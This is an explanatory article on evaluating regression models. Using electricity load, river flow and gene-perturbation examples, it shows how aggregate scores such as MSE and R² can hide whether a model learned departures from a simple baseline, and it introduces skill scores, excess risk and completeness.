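# Aggregate error, excess error and whether a model has learned the departures from a baseline

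## Error, baseline, deviation and noise

Aggregate error is a model's average error over a test set. It is the usual way to compare regression models, which predict quantities. In many tasks, a very simple rule, called the baseline, comes close to the right answer in nearly every case, but users care about the departures from it. A model can therefore have a low aggregate error without having learned those departures. Excess error, which is a model's error minus that of a named reference predictor, is one of several measures that help distinguish a model that has learned the departures from one that only reproduces the baseline.

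Hourly electricity demand, or load, is an everyday example because it follows people's habits. In the United States, load is lowest around 5 a.m., peaks at some time during the day and falls again late in the evening, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Hourly electricity consumption varies throughout the day and across seasons* (2020). It is also lower on weekends and holidays, when many offices close. A forecaster who knows only the hour, the weekday and the season can therefore do rather well. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026), Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues studied a teaching building in Delft, in the Netherlands. Over a year and a half, copying the reading from the same hour one week earlier accounted for about 59% of the variation in the building's load.

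Electricity load departs from its usual pattern on holidays and during heat waves. The Delft building used an average of 176 kWh per hour on workdays and 88 kWh per hour on holidays. Heat raises load instead. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026), written for the EIA, reports that the Texas grid reached a record 91.1 gigawatts (GW) during a heat wave on 22 July 2026, 6% above its previous peak. S&P Global (2026) put the same peak at 91.3 GW, using the grid operator's data, and gave the 2021–2025 average for that date as 73 GW.

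### Four common measures

Here yᵢ is the observed outcome in test case i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and n is the number of cases. Suppose a building uses 100, 120, 160 and 180 kWh in four successive hours, and a model predicts 100, 120, 160 and 200 kWh. The model is right for the first three hours and 20 kWh too high for the fourth.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors:

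MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = (0 + 0 + 0 + 20²) / 4 = 100

Its unit is the square of the original unit, so researchers often report the square root, RMSE, which here is 10 kWh.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, without squaring:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| = (0 + 0 + 0 + 20) / 4 = 5 kWh

MSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, so the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a case with two models and 100 predictions each. Model A is wrong by 2 units every time. Model B is wrong by 0.5 units 95 times and by 30 units five times. Model B has a slightly lower MAE (1.975 against 2.000) but a much higher RMSE (6.726 against 2.000). If the five large errors fall in the heat-wave hours, Model B is far worse during the heat wave but still looks better by MAE.

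R², the coefficient of determination, compares the squared error with that of a constant prediction, the mean ȳ of the test outcomes:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² = 1 − 400 / 4000 = 0.90

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than predicting the mean, and negative for a worse one. Its denominator depends on how widely the test outcomes vary, so similar errors can give very different values. In Delft, one forecasting model had an MAE of 16.9 kWh on workdays and 17.9 kWh on holidays, but its R² was 0.910 on workdays and −0.086 on holidays. Most of the gap comes from the denominator, because the standard deviation of hourly load was 79 kWh on workdays and only 34 kWh on holidays. The rest comes from a few large misses, which raised the holiday RMSE to 35 kWh, slightly more than the standard deviation of holiday load.

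Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line when plotted against each other. With m for the mean prediction (145 kWh in the example):

r = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √[Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷᵢ − m)²] = 4800 / √(4000 × 5900) ≈ 0.99

Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, leaves the correlation r unchanged. Baygin and colleagues considered a predictor that overshot each of 21 targets between 40 and 60 by 15. Its correlation was 1.00 and its R² was −5.136.

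### Baseline, deviation and noise

None of these four numbers shows where a model's accuracy comes from. For that it helps to split each outcome into three parts:

y = b(x) + d(x) + ε

Here x stands for all the inputs the model may use to make its prediction. The baseline b(x) is a simple predictor that uses none of the information whose effect is being tested. The deviation d(x) is the true expected outcome given x, minus the baseline's prediction. The noise ε is the actual outcome minus its true expected value given x, so it averages zero for any x.

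In the Texas example, the baseline is 73 GW and the outcome is 91.3 GW, so the observed departure is 18.3 GW. That figure is d(x) + ε, and separating the two terms takes many comparable days. Heat does not account for all of the 18.3 GW, because Texas demand has been growing, which lifts 2026 above a five-year average in any weather. The state was hotter on 19 July 2022 than on the record day, yet load that summer never reached 85.5 GW, the record set in 2023.

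Working forecasters use additive models like this one. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) starts from a model in which French national load is a sum of effects plus random noise. The effects include the time of year, the day of the week, bank holidays, "bridge" days between a holiday and a weekend, school holidays, temperature and cloud cover. An evaluator interested in holidays could put the seasonal, weekly and weather effects into b(x) and the holiday effects into d(x). Moving an effect from one to the other would not change the equation for the load.

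The noise floor is the error that remains for the best possible predictor given the inputs. Under MSE, the best predictor is the true expected outcome, b(x) + d(x), and the floor is the average variance of ε. (Under MAE, the best predictor is the median outcome, and the floor is the average distance from it.) The floor depends on which inputs are available. De Vilmarest and colleagues had weather forecasts from three sources. Load models that used one source each had an RMSE between 1,112 and 1,251 megawatts in 2023, and a weighted combination of the three reached 1,085. Some of what looked like noise with one weather forecast was predictable with three. Nobody can rerun a day of French electricity demand to measure the floor directly, so the error of the best model so far is only an estimate of the floor's upper limit.

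A deviation is structured when the inputs predict it. Holidays are a clear example, since the calendar fixes their dates years ahead. One way to check for structure is to give a model the relevant inputs and see whether its error on new data falls. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts load up to a year ahead in 24 European countries, with and without terms for holidays. The holiday terms cut the MAE from 2.693 to 2.324 GW in Germany, or 14%, and from 3.804 to 3.761 GW in France, about 1%. French load depends so heavily on electric heating that the Christmas dip is hard to see, and the model had no term for the large drop in August.

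Whether a deviation counts as structured therefore depends on what x contains. The first COVID-19 lockdowns lowered load by an estimated 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. If a model's only inputs are the calendar and the temperature, that drop is part of ε, even though it has a real cause. When Zimmermann and Ziel added the lockdown dates as an input, the drop became part of d(x) and the average error fell in both countries. A forecaster in early 2020 could not have done the same, because the dates were available only in hindsight.

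An outlier is any observation far from the others, whatever the reason. It may be a faulty reading. EIA (2020) warns that the automatic feeds through which the agency collects hourly load can contain anomalous values, which it works with grid operators to correct. An outlier may also be a rare draw of noise, or a large deviation that the inputs predict well, like a record peak on a very hot afternoon. Careless cleaning removes all three kinds. Zimmermann and Ziel avoided this by comparing each hour with the running median of three consecutive hours, which catches isolated spikes but leaves holidays alone because they lower load for many hours in a row.

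A model's own error in a given case, the residual, is different again. It is the outcome minus the prediction, and by the equation above it has two parts:

y − ŷ = [b(x) + d(x) − ŷ] + ε

Only the part in brackets is a failing of the model. A model that returns exactly b(x) has a residual of d(x) + ε, so it misses the whole deviation. The next section explains how such a model can still have a low average error. Conversely, a model that has learned the deviation can do well on unusual days. Results for holidays are mixed. In *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025), forecasts for one group of households had a daily error of around 10% on most days from October to mid-December. Errors peaked over Christmas, and on one sample day the error was 36.6%. By contrast, *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025) found that errors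 varied less on holidays than on working days, probably because consumption is more uniform when factories, shops and schools are shut.

Residuals can have a pattern that an aggregate score does not show. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, obtained an R² of 0.967 for a model that estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. They point out that a plot of the residuals is needed to tell whether the errors are random or grow for the sickest patients. However, a pattern in the residuals does not prove that the model is at fault. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, give the hypothetical case of a replacement sensor that reads slightly off. The errors rise steadily and look systematic, but recalibrating the sensor removes them with no change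 to the model.

### Choosing the baseline

The evaluator chooses the baseline, and the deviation depends on that choice. The table shows how much the deviation varies across three candidate baselines for the Delft building. The RMSE column gives each baseline's own error over the 57 test days. The RMSE for the mean is calculated from the RMSE and R² that Vasulkar and colleagues report for the other two baselines.

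| Baseline | What the deviation contains | RMSE (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean load of the test period | The daily and weekly cycles, holidays, weather | about 67 |
| Same hour on the previous day | Changes between workdays and weekends, the start and end of a closure, changes in the weather since yesterday | 60.5 |
| Same hour in the previous week | Holidays, changes in the weather since last week | 53.3 |

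The first baseline is the one used in R², the mean of the test targets. Measured against it, a model's score improves when it predicts routine patterns, such as people sleeping at night. The baseline also uses information that no forecaster has, since the mean of a period isn't known until the period is over. In the constructed example with targets between 40 and 60, predicting the test mean gives an R² of exactly 0, while predicting the training mean of 45 gives −0.682.

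The two copying baselines have a different flaw, which is that they carry over whatever was unusual in the hour they copy, including its noise. If last Monday was a holiday, the weekly rule predicts a low load for this Monday, so an ordinary day shows up as a departure. The effect of a two-week closure disappears from the deviation in the second week because the baseline now includes it. The same happens in a heat wave. Texas load had already peaked at 87.4 GW on 21 July. The record on 22 July was 3.9 GW above that peak but 18.3 GW above the five-year average.

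A more elaborate baseline can average many past readings for the same hour and weekday, but the size of the holiday effect still depends on which weekday the holiday falls on. When Labour Day fell on a Sunday in 2016, German load barely dropped below the baseline, which was already low for a Sunday.

The choice of baseline should depend on the question being tested. The baseline must leave out temperature when testing whether a model has learned the effect of heat, but should include it when testing whether the model has learned holidays, or else the effect of a cold Christmas will be mixed with the effect of the holiday. Weather is hard to separate cleanly from other influences. In March 2020 the New York grid operator reported that morning electricity use was 6 to 9% below typical patterns, and EIA cautioned that isolating the impact of such events from that of the weather can be challenging.

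### When departures matter more than ordinary cases

Departures from a baseline deserve more weight than their number suggests when a decision depends on them. A biologist testing a drug on cells wants to know what it changes. Most genes in a treated cell will behave much as they did before, so a model that predicts no change will be nearly right about nearly every gene. But that prediction is no use to the biologist, who could make it without a model. Similarly, whether a new crystal is stable depends on a small difference in energy between it and competing arrangements of the same elements. A model may predict the total energy to within a fraction of a percent and still get the sign of that difference wrong.

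In other cases it is reasonable to care about the average. A company that buys electricity for a year at a fixed price pays for the total, and an error of 10 kWh costs about the same on a Tuesday in March as on Christmas Day. A grid operator, however, must have enough capacity for the worst hour.

The Delft study shows that the two aims can require different models. Vasulkar and colleagues ran two versions of TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google Research pretrained on many other time series. The first used only the building's past consumption, while the second also used the calendar, opening hours and weather. Over all 57 test days their MAEs were nearly equal, at 20.01 and 19.97 kWh. On the 11 holidays the extra inputs cut the MAE from 34.40 to 24.76 kWh, but on workdays they raised it from 16.65 to 18.85 kWh. The second version therefore suits a building manager who wants to turn down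 the heating and ventilation during closures, and the first suits one who plans only for teaching days.

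## How a low average error can come from the baseline alone

Averages can hide more than the holiday errors in the Delft study. A model can have a low average error while knowing nothing at all about the deviation. The argument has four steps:

1. An aggregate score averages the errors over all test cases.
2. In many tasks, the baseline accounts for most of the variation in the outcomes.
3. A model can learn the baseline without learning the deviation.
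4. Therefore, a good aggregate score does not show that a model has learned the deviation.

River flow is a good example because many rivers rise and fall at about the same time every year. Hydrologists often score their models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R². Schaefli and Gupta (2007) describe a case in which predicting the mean flow for each calendar day gave an efficiency of 0.85. These predictions depend only on the date, so they are the same in a drought as in a wet year.

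Full hydrologic models can have the same weakness. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, analysed simulations from 18 regional and global models. Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies were highest in strongly seasonal catchments, but the models simulated differences between years worse there than in less seasonal catchments.

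A model with a high score may well have learned the deviation from the baseline, but we can't tell from the score alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a building's hourly load has a variance of 100 kWh² and is the sum of three independent parts: a baseline with variance 97, a deviation with variance 2, and noise with variance 1. The deviation and the noise both average zero. Variances of independent parts add up, so the MSE of each model below is the sum of the variances of the parts it gets wrong. R² is 1 − MSE/100.

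| Model | What it predicts | What it gets wrong | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Baseline and deviation | Noise (1) | 1 | 0.99 |
| A | Baseline only | Deviation (2), noise (1) | 3 | 0.97 |
| B | Baseline and half the variance of the deviation | Rest of the deviation (1), noise (1) | 2 | 0.98 |
| C | Deviation in full, baseline with errors | Baseline errors (2), noise (1) | 3 | 0.97 |

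Model A has an R² of 0.97 without accounting for holidays or heat waves. Model B might account for holidays but not heat waves. It has then learned half of what there is to learn about deviations from the baseline, but its R² is only 0.01 higher than model A's, and even a perfect model's would be only 0.02 higher.

Model C has learned exactly how holidays and heat change the load, but it makes errors on ordinary hours, such as predicting the morning rise too early on some days and too late on others. Its MSE and R² are the same as model A's, and the correlation is about 0.985 for both. A manager who wants to know how much load a heat wave adds can still get a good estimate from model C by averaging its predictions over many hot hours and comparing the result with the average for ordinary hours. Model A can't provide this estimate because its predictions contain no effect of heat.

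Models like C exist in practice. *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (2026) evaluates STATE, a neural network that predicts how altering one gene changes the activity of the others. The baseline was each gene's mean activity in the training data. STATE captured some of the differences between one alteration and another, but its errors in each gene's ordinary level and in the size of the effects outweighed this gain. Its MSE was 6.504 thousandths, against 6.154 for the baseline. Replacing STATE's ordinary gene levels with the training means lowered its MSE to 6.107, slightly better than the baseline.

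Models with similar scores can also err in opposite directions. In *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*, Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) compare a model that consistently underestimates with one that consistently overestimates. The first has an MAE of 9.02 and an RMSE of 10.57, and the second has an MAE of 9.34 and an RMSE of 10.94. The direction can matter a great deal when, for example, a model predicts how long a machine part will last, because an overestimate risks a breakdown while an underestimate only leads to early maintenance.

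### Rare departures

In the worked example, the deviation could be spread over all hours. Often it is concentrated in a few. Suppose instead that the baseline has a variance of 100 and there is no noise, but in a random 3% of hours the load is 10 kWh above the baseline. A model that always predicts the baseline has these scores:

- MAE = 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 kWh
- RMSE = √(0.03 × 10²) = √3 ≈ 1.7 kWh
- R² = 1 − 3 / 102.91 ≈ 0.97
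- r = √(100 / 102.91) ≈ 0.99

(The total variance is 102.91 because the departures add 0.03 × 0.97 × 10² = 2.91.)

All four numbers look good, yet the model misses every departure. Each miss is as large as the standard deviation of the baseline itself.

Another model might predict every departure but be off by 0.5 kWh in every hour. Its MAE is 0.5 kWh, which is worse than that of the model that ignores the departures. Its RMSE is also 0.5 kWh, much better than the other model's 1.7 kWh, so here RMSE ranks the two models in the more useful order.

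RMSE, like MAE, shrinks as departures become rarer. If a share p of the cases depart by an amount D, a model that ignores them has an MAE of pD and an RMSE of D√p. If departures of 10 kWh occur in 0.3% of hours instead of 3%, the MAE falls to 0.03 kWh and the RMSE to about 0.55 kWh, although missing any one departure matters just as much.

Noise makes missed departures even harder to see in the average error. Suppose the noise has an average size of 2 kWh and never exceeds 10 kWh. A perfect model then has an MAE of 2.00 kWh, and a model that ignores every departure has an MAE of 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 10 = 2.24 kWh. A reader who saw only the second figure would have no reason to suspect that the model had missed the departures.

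One warning sign is a large gap between RMSE and MAE. RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE when errors follow a normal distribution, but 5.8 times MAE for the model that ignores the 3% in the noise-free example. On household electricity data, Liu and colleagues obtained an MAE of 0.0216 and an RMSE of 0.0401, a ratio of about 1.9, which they attribute to short spikes in consumption. A high ratio shows that a small share of cases accounts for much of the error, but not which cases these are or whether a better model could have predicted them.

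Departures from a baseline are often rare in other fields too. In cell biology, altering one gene typically changes tens to hundreds of others out of thousands. In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) found a model with a correlation of 0.977 on whole profiles but only 0.076 on the changes. The problem is also well known in classification. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with 100 positives among 10,000 cases. A rule that labels every case negative is right 99.0% of the time. A screening model that finds 80 of the positives is right only 94.9% of the time, because it also raises 495 false alarms.

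### What subtracting the baseline changes

An obvious remedy is to subtract the baseline from both the outcome and the prediction, so that only departures count. For some measures this makes no difference at all. The baseline cancels out of each error:

(y − b) − (ŷ − b) = y − ŷ

Subtracting the same baseline from the predictions and the true values leaves every error unchanged, so any measure that depends only on the errors, including MSE, RMSE and MAE, also stays the same. This holds even if the baseline is a poor one. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) notes that, for gene activity, RMSE does not depend on which reference profile researchers subtract.

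Measures that divide by some quantity, called a normaliser, do change. R² divides by the variance of the outcomes, correlation divides by the spreads of the outcomes and the predictions, and percentage error divides each error by the outcome.

In the four-hour example from the previous section, the building used 100, 120, 160 and 180 kWh, and the model predicted 100, 120, 160 and 200. If the usual loads for those hours are 95, 125, 150 and 190, the actual departures are +5, −5, +10 and −10, and the predicted departures are +5, −5, +10 and +10. In the last hour, the model predicted a load 10 kWh above the usual level when the actual load was 10 kWh below it.

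| Measure | On the load itself | After subtracting the usual load |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 100 | 100 |
| MAE | 5 kWh | 5 kWh |
| R² | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 2.8% | 50% |

An identity in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) explains why the correlation falls so far. Let s be the standard deviation of the outcomes and ŝ that of the predictions, with ȳ and m for their means as before. Then:

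MSE = (m − ȳ)² + (ŝ − s)² + 2sŝ(1 − r)

The last term multiplies the shortfall in correlation, 1 − r, by 2sŝ. In the four-hour example, 2sŝ is about 2,430 for the load itself, so a shortfall of only 0.012 adds 29 to the MSE. Subtracting the baseline reduces 2sŝ to about 97 but leaves the MSE at 100. The last term is now about 72, which corresponds to a shortfall of 0.74. The error can therefore be large even when the correlation is close to 1, if the baseline varies widely.

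Model A is the extreme case. After the subtraction, it predicts a departure of zero in every hour, so its R² drops from 0.97 to 0. Its correlation is undefined because its predictions no longer vary. Several measures in the next section use this kind of subtraction.

Percentage error is a poor way to measure error on departures, because many departures are close to zero. Small values are a problem even when no baseline is subtracted. Liu and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals in Seoul with an MAE of about 15 bicycles, but hours with little demand dominated their mean percentage error of 16.6%. Subtracting the usual demand would bring many more hours close to zero, and the percentage would be undefined for any hour with no departure.

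### Objections to the argument

The same cancellation is an argument for plain MSE. If two models both reproduce the baseline, the difference between their MSEs does not depend on how much the baseline varies. In the worked example, models A and B differ by 1, and MSE would still rank B above A by the same margin if the variance of the baseline were 9,700 instead of 97. A large baseline does not make the difference harder to detect either, because the baseline cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's squared error from the other's for each test case.

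Such a comparison ranks the models correctly but makes it hard to see how much the better one has learned. With a baseline variance of 9,700, R² is 0.9997 for model A, which has learned none of the deviation, and 0.9998 for model B, which has learned half of it. Both values round to 1.000.

The defence is weaker when the models differ in how well they reproduce the baseline, because MSE ranks models by total error, whatever the source. Suppose model C has learned the whole deviation. It would rank just above model A if its baseline errors had a variance of 1.9, and just below if the variance were 2.1.

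A score can also be too good to come from the baseline alone. In the worked example, no model that uses only the baseline's inputs can have an MSE below 3 on a large enough test set, so a model with an MSE of 2.5 must have learned something about the deviation. If the noise floor is known, we can calculate a minimum for how much the model has learned. An MSE of 1.5 is 0.5 above the noise floor of 1. The deviation has a variance of 2, so a model with that MSE must have learned at least three quarters of the variance.

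The four-step argument therefore applies only to scores that the baseline could have reached alone. An R² of 0.97 sounds impressive because readers compare it with 0 and 1. The relevant range here is 0.97 to 0.99, and readers can't tell where the model falls in that range without knowing the baseline's score.

Some users reasonably care only about the average. If a company's costs rise with the squared error in the same way at every hour, the errors of models A and C cost it the same amount, so it has no reason to prefer model C for having learned the effect of holidays. It would still want to know the baseline's error, to avoid paying for a model that does no better than a free rule.

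Even these users are better served by errors in ordinary units than by R², which depends on how widely the test outcomes vary, as the Delft holidays showed. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) examines models that predict the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard ship. In one time-block validation scheme, a physics formula with only three fitted parameters had an average R² of −2.78, with a spread of 3.23. A formula that simple can hardly overfit, so the low and erratic scores came from the validation scheme. A captain planning a voyage can use an error in litres per hour but can't tell from an R² of −2.78 how far off the fuel estimate will be.

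### Why training on the average favours the baseline

Developers usually train a model to minimise the same kind of average error that they later report, so training does little to make the model learn small departures from the baseline. In the worked example, learning the baseline cuts the MSE from 100 to 3, and learning the whole deviation only cuts it from 3 to 1.

The imbalance also affects the order of learning. Take a very simple model, ŷ = u·b(x) + v·d(x), whose weights u and v both start at 0 and should both end at 1. To keep the formula short, suppose the baseline averages zero. The error is then:

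MSE = 97(1 − u)² + 2(1 − v)² + 1

Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The slope is 194(1 − u) for the baseline weight and 4(1 − v) for the deviation weight, so at the start it is almost 50 times steeper for the baseline. With a step size of 0.005, each step closes 97% of the remaining gap in u and only 2% of the gap in v. After one step the MSE has fallen from 100 to about 3.01. The deviation weight takes roughly 35 steps to reach one half, and by then the MSE is about 1.5. A developer who stops when the error curve looks flat may end up with a model close to model A.

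A larger step size does not help much, because above about 0.0103 the baseline weight overshoots by more at each step and training diverges. Subtracting a known baseline from the training targets does help. It leaves the error of any given model unchanged, as the identity above shows, but training starts with the baseline already right, so the step size can be almost 50 times larger.

Two common features of training also push a model towards the baseline. One is a penalty on large weights, which developers add to prevent overfitting. If the penalty is 2(u² + v²), the best values are 97/99, or 0.98, for u and 2/4, or 0.5, for v, so the penalty halves the predicted deviation but barely changes the predicted baseline.

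A model may also stay at or near the baseline because its inputs do not identify the unusual cases. In the noise-free example with departures in 3% of hours, a model that cannot tell which hours these are minimizes MAE by predicting the baseline exactly and minimizes MSE by adding 0.3 kWh to the baseline in every hour.

Neural networks are more complicated than this two-weight model, but theory suggests a similar order of learning. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) proves that, in simplified networks, the directions in which the data vary most converge first. It also gives experimental evidence for ordinary networks and links the effect to the benefit of stopping training early. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such networks learn the strongest component first, after which the error plateaus until they learn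 the next. It is unclear whether this always happens when the components interact during training.

The order in which a model learns components also depends on the training method. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain that gradient descent learns a component in time inversely proportional to its strength, so one a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long. In their analysis, a simplified version of Muon, a newer method used to train several large language models, learns all components at the same speed and so finishes the small ones first. On a test task that required one shared rule across several kinds of input, the simplified version fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new combinations of input and output, which gradient descent handled well.

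A more direct test is to change how the error is averaged and retrain the model. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diversity by Design* with GEARS, a neural network that predicts the effects of altering genes. They trained one version with plain MSE and another with a weighted MSE, which gives more weight to the genes that distinguish one alteration from the others. They then scored each version with a weighted R² on departures from the average altered cell. A model that always predicts that average scores at or just below zero.

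On pairs of altered genes, the median weighted score was −0.068 for the model trained with plain MSE and 0.555 for the one trained with weighted MSE. The weighted score favours a model trained with the same weights, so the researchers also computed an unweighted correlation on the genes that distinguish each alteration, and this improved too. The model trained with plain MSE had shrunk its predictions towards the mean of the dataset.

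The pairs were a fairly easy test because the training data included the effect of altering each gene on its own. For genes whose alterations were not in the training data, the weighted version again did better than the plain one, but by less. It beat the mean baseline when Mejia and colleagues looked only at the 5% of alterations that changed the most genes.

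## Measures that compare error with a reference

"Excess error" always means a difference between two errors, but the error being subtracted varies. Some researchers subtract the error of a baseline, so a negative result means the model did better than the baseline. Others subtract the error of the best achievable predictor, so the result can't be negative and zero is ideal. Learning theorists sometimes subtract the error of the best model within a chosen family, and statisticians have also used the phrase for a model's error on new data minus its error on its training data.

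In the previous section's worked example, model A and the baseline both have an MSE of 3, the noise floor is 1, and a constant prediction of the mean load has an MSE of 100. Model A's excess error is therefore 0 relative to the baseline, 2 relative to the best predictor, and −97 relative to the constant prediction.

### Gain over a baseline

Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of weather researchers, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance. Two other common references are persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and climatology (the long-run average for the place and date).

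The skill score expresses this comparison as a number:

Skill score = 1 − (model's error) / (baseline's error)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, as with R², and a score of 0 means the model is no better than the baseline. With MSE, the skill score is the share of the baseline's squared error that the model removes. Model B, which captures half the variance of the deviation, has a skill score of 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Models A and C both score 0. The gene model STATE had a larger error than its baseline, so its skill score was negative, at −0.06.

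R² is a skill score whose baseline is the mean of the test outcomes. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which the hydrologists Nash and Sutcliffe proposed in 1970 to compare models across rivers and periods, uses the same baseline. For rivers where the mean flow is too crude a reference, *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment* (Mathevet, Michel and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1978 proposal to use the long-term average for each calendar day instead.

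Changing the reference can change a model's score a lot. In Schaefli and Gupta's river, calendar-day averages reached an efficiency of 0.85, which leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. A full model with an efficiency of 0.90 would leave 10% unexplained, so its skill score against the averages would be only 1 − 0.10/0.15 = 0.33.

Skill scores have no lower limit, so a few very low scores can dominate an average over many rivers. Mathevet and colleagues proposed dividing the efficiency E by 2 − E, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. On this scale, an efficiency of 0.33 becomes 0.2.

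For time series such as monthly sales, many forecasters use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2006:

MASE = (model's MAE on the test period) / (naive forecast's MAE on the training period)

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's mean absolute error on the test data by that of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast copies the latest observation or, for seasonal data, the one from the same point in the previous season, like the weekly copying rule for the Delft building. A MASE below 1 means that the model's errors were smaller on average than the naive forecast's errors in training. Taking the denominator from the training period keeps the ratio stable when the test period is short or unusually flat. However, if the test period is harder to predict than the training period, a model can beat the naive forecast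 on the test data and still have a MASE above 1.

If the errors in the worked example are normally distributed, and the baseline is the naive forecast and has the same error in both periods, models A and C have a MASE of 1 and model B has a MASE of √(2/3), or about 0.82.

### Distance from the best achievable predictor

A skill score of 0.33 may be close to the best possible result or far from it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models predict cases they have not seen, takes its reference from the other end. A model's risk is its expected error on a new case, R(f), and its excess risk is

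Excess risk = R(f) − R(f\*)

where f\* is the best possible predictor given the inputs. R(f\*) is the noise floor.

Under squared error, f\* is b(x) + d(x), so a model's error in one case is [f\*(x) − f(x)] + ε. When we square this and average over all cases, the cross term disappears because the noise averages zero for any x:

MSE = average of [f\*(x) − f(x)]² + average of ε²

The last term is the noise floor, so the excess risk is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best ones. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) uses this property to compare distances by comparing errors. Model B has an excess risk of 1 kWh², so its predictions are typically about 1 kWh from the best ones. Models A and C each have an excess risk of 2 kWh², so their predictions are typically about 1.4 kWh from the best ones.

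Learning theorists often split excess risk into two parts. Approximation error is the gap in risk between the best predictor and the best model in the family being considered. Estimation error is the gap in risk between that model and the one that training produced. Suppose a developer considers only models that use the baseline's inputs, such as the hour and the weekday. Model A is the best of these, so its estimation error is 0 and all its excess risk is approximation error. More training data would not reduce that error, but adding temperature as an input might.

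*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) describes a counterpart in data compression to the excess risk of a model that predicts probabilities. The best code for a set of messages gives the most likely ones the shortest codewords. A code that assumes the wrong probabilities needs longer messages on average, and the excess length equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

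Regret, a related measure for a sequence of predictions or decisions, is a forecaster's total error minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a forecaster picks one of three weather services each day, the reference is the service that did best over the whole year. Regret can be negative when the forecaster may also mix the services, since a mixture can beat the best single forecast, as it did for French electricity load. Computing regret doesn't require knowing the noise floor, since the error of every fixed choice is known by the end of the year. But a forecaster with low regret can still have a large error if all the fixed choices were poor.

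Excess risk also makes comparisons between subgroups fairer when some are noisier than others. A later section covers this use.

### Completeness

Completeness combines the two ends:

Completeness = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − noise floor)

Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that a model achieves. The idea comes from economics, where Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan used it to judge theories of human behaviour in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017). They point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting whether a stock goes up or down, but extremely weak for predicting a planet's movement. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the general formula in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), and a journal version, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, followed in 2022.

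Model B's completeness is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and models A and C have a completeness of 0. Completeness is also the model's skill score divided by the best predictor's skill score, which for model B is 0.33/0.67. Completeness equals the skill score only if there is no noise.

Completeness still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the mean load, with an MSE of 100, model A's completeness is 97/99, or 0.98. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang note in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* that with squared error and a baseline of this kind, completeness reduces to a form of R². It is the R² the model would have if the outcomes contained no noise.

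### Deviation scores

Models A and C have the same MSE, so no difference or ratio of MSEs can distinguish them. A deviation score can, because it compares the predicted departures from the baseline with the observed ones. Meteorologists have long used one called the anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from climatology. In our notation, it is the correlation between ŷ − b(x) and y − b(x).

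Model C's predicted departures are the deviation (variance 2) plus its own independent baseline errors (variance 2), so their variance is 4. The observed departures are the deviation plus noise, with a variance of 3. The two share only the deviation, so their correlation is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. Model A's correlation is undefined, as noted earlier. Even the perfect model reaches only 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82, because it can't predict the noise.

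| Model | MSE | Skill score | Excess risk | Completeness | Correlation of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A (baseline only) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| B (half the variance of the deviation) | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| C (whole deviation, errors in the baseline) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |

Dividing a model's correlation by the perfect model's correlation gives the model's correlation with the true, noise-free deviation. For models B and C, this is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71.

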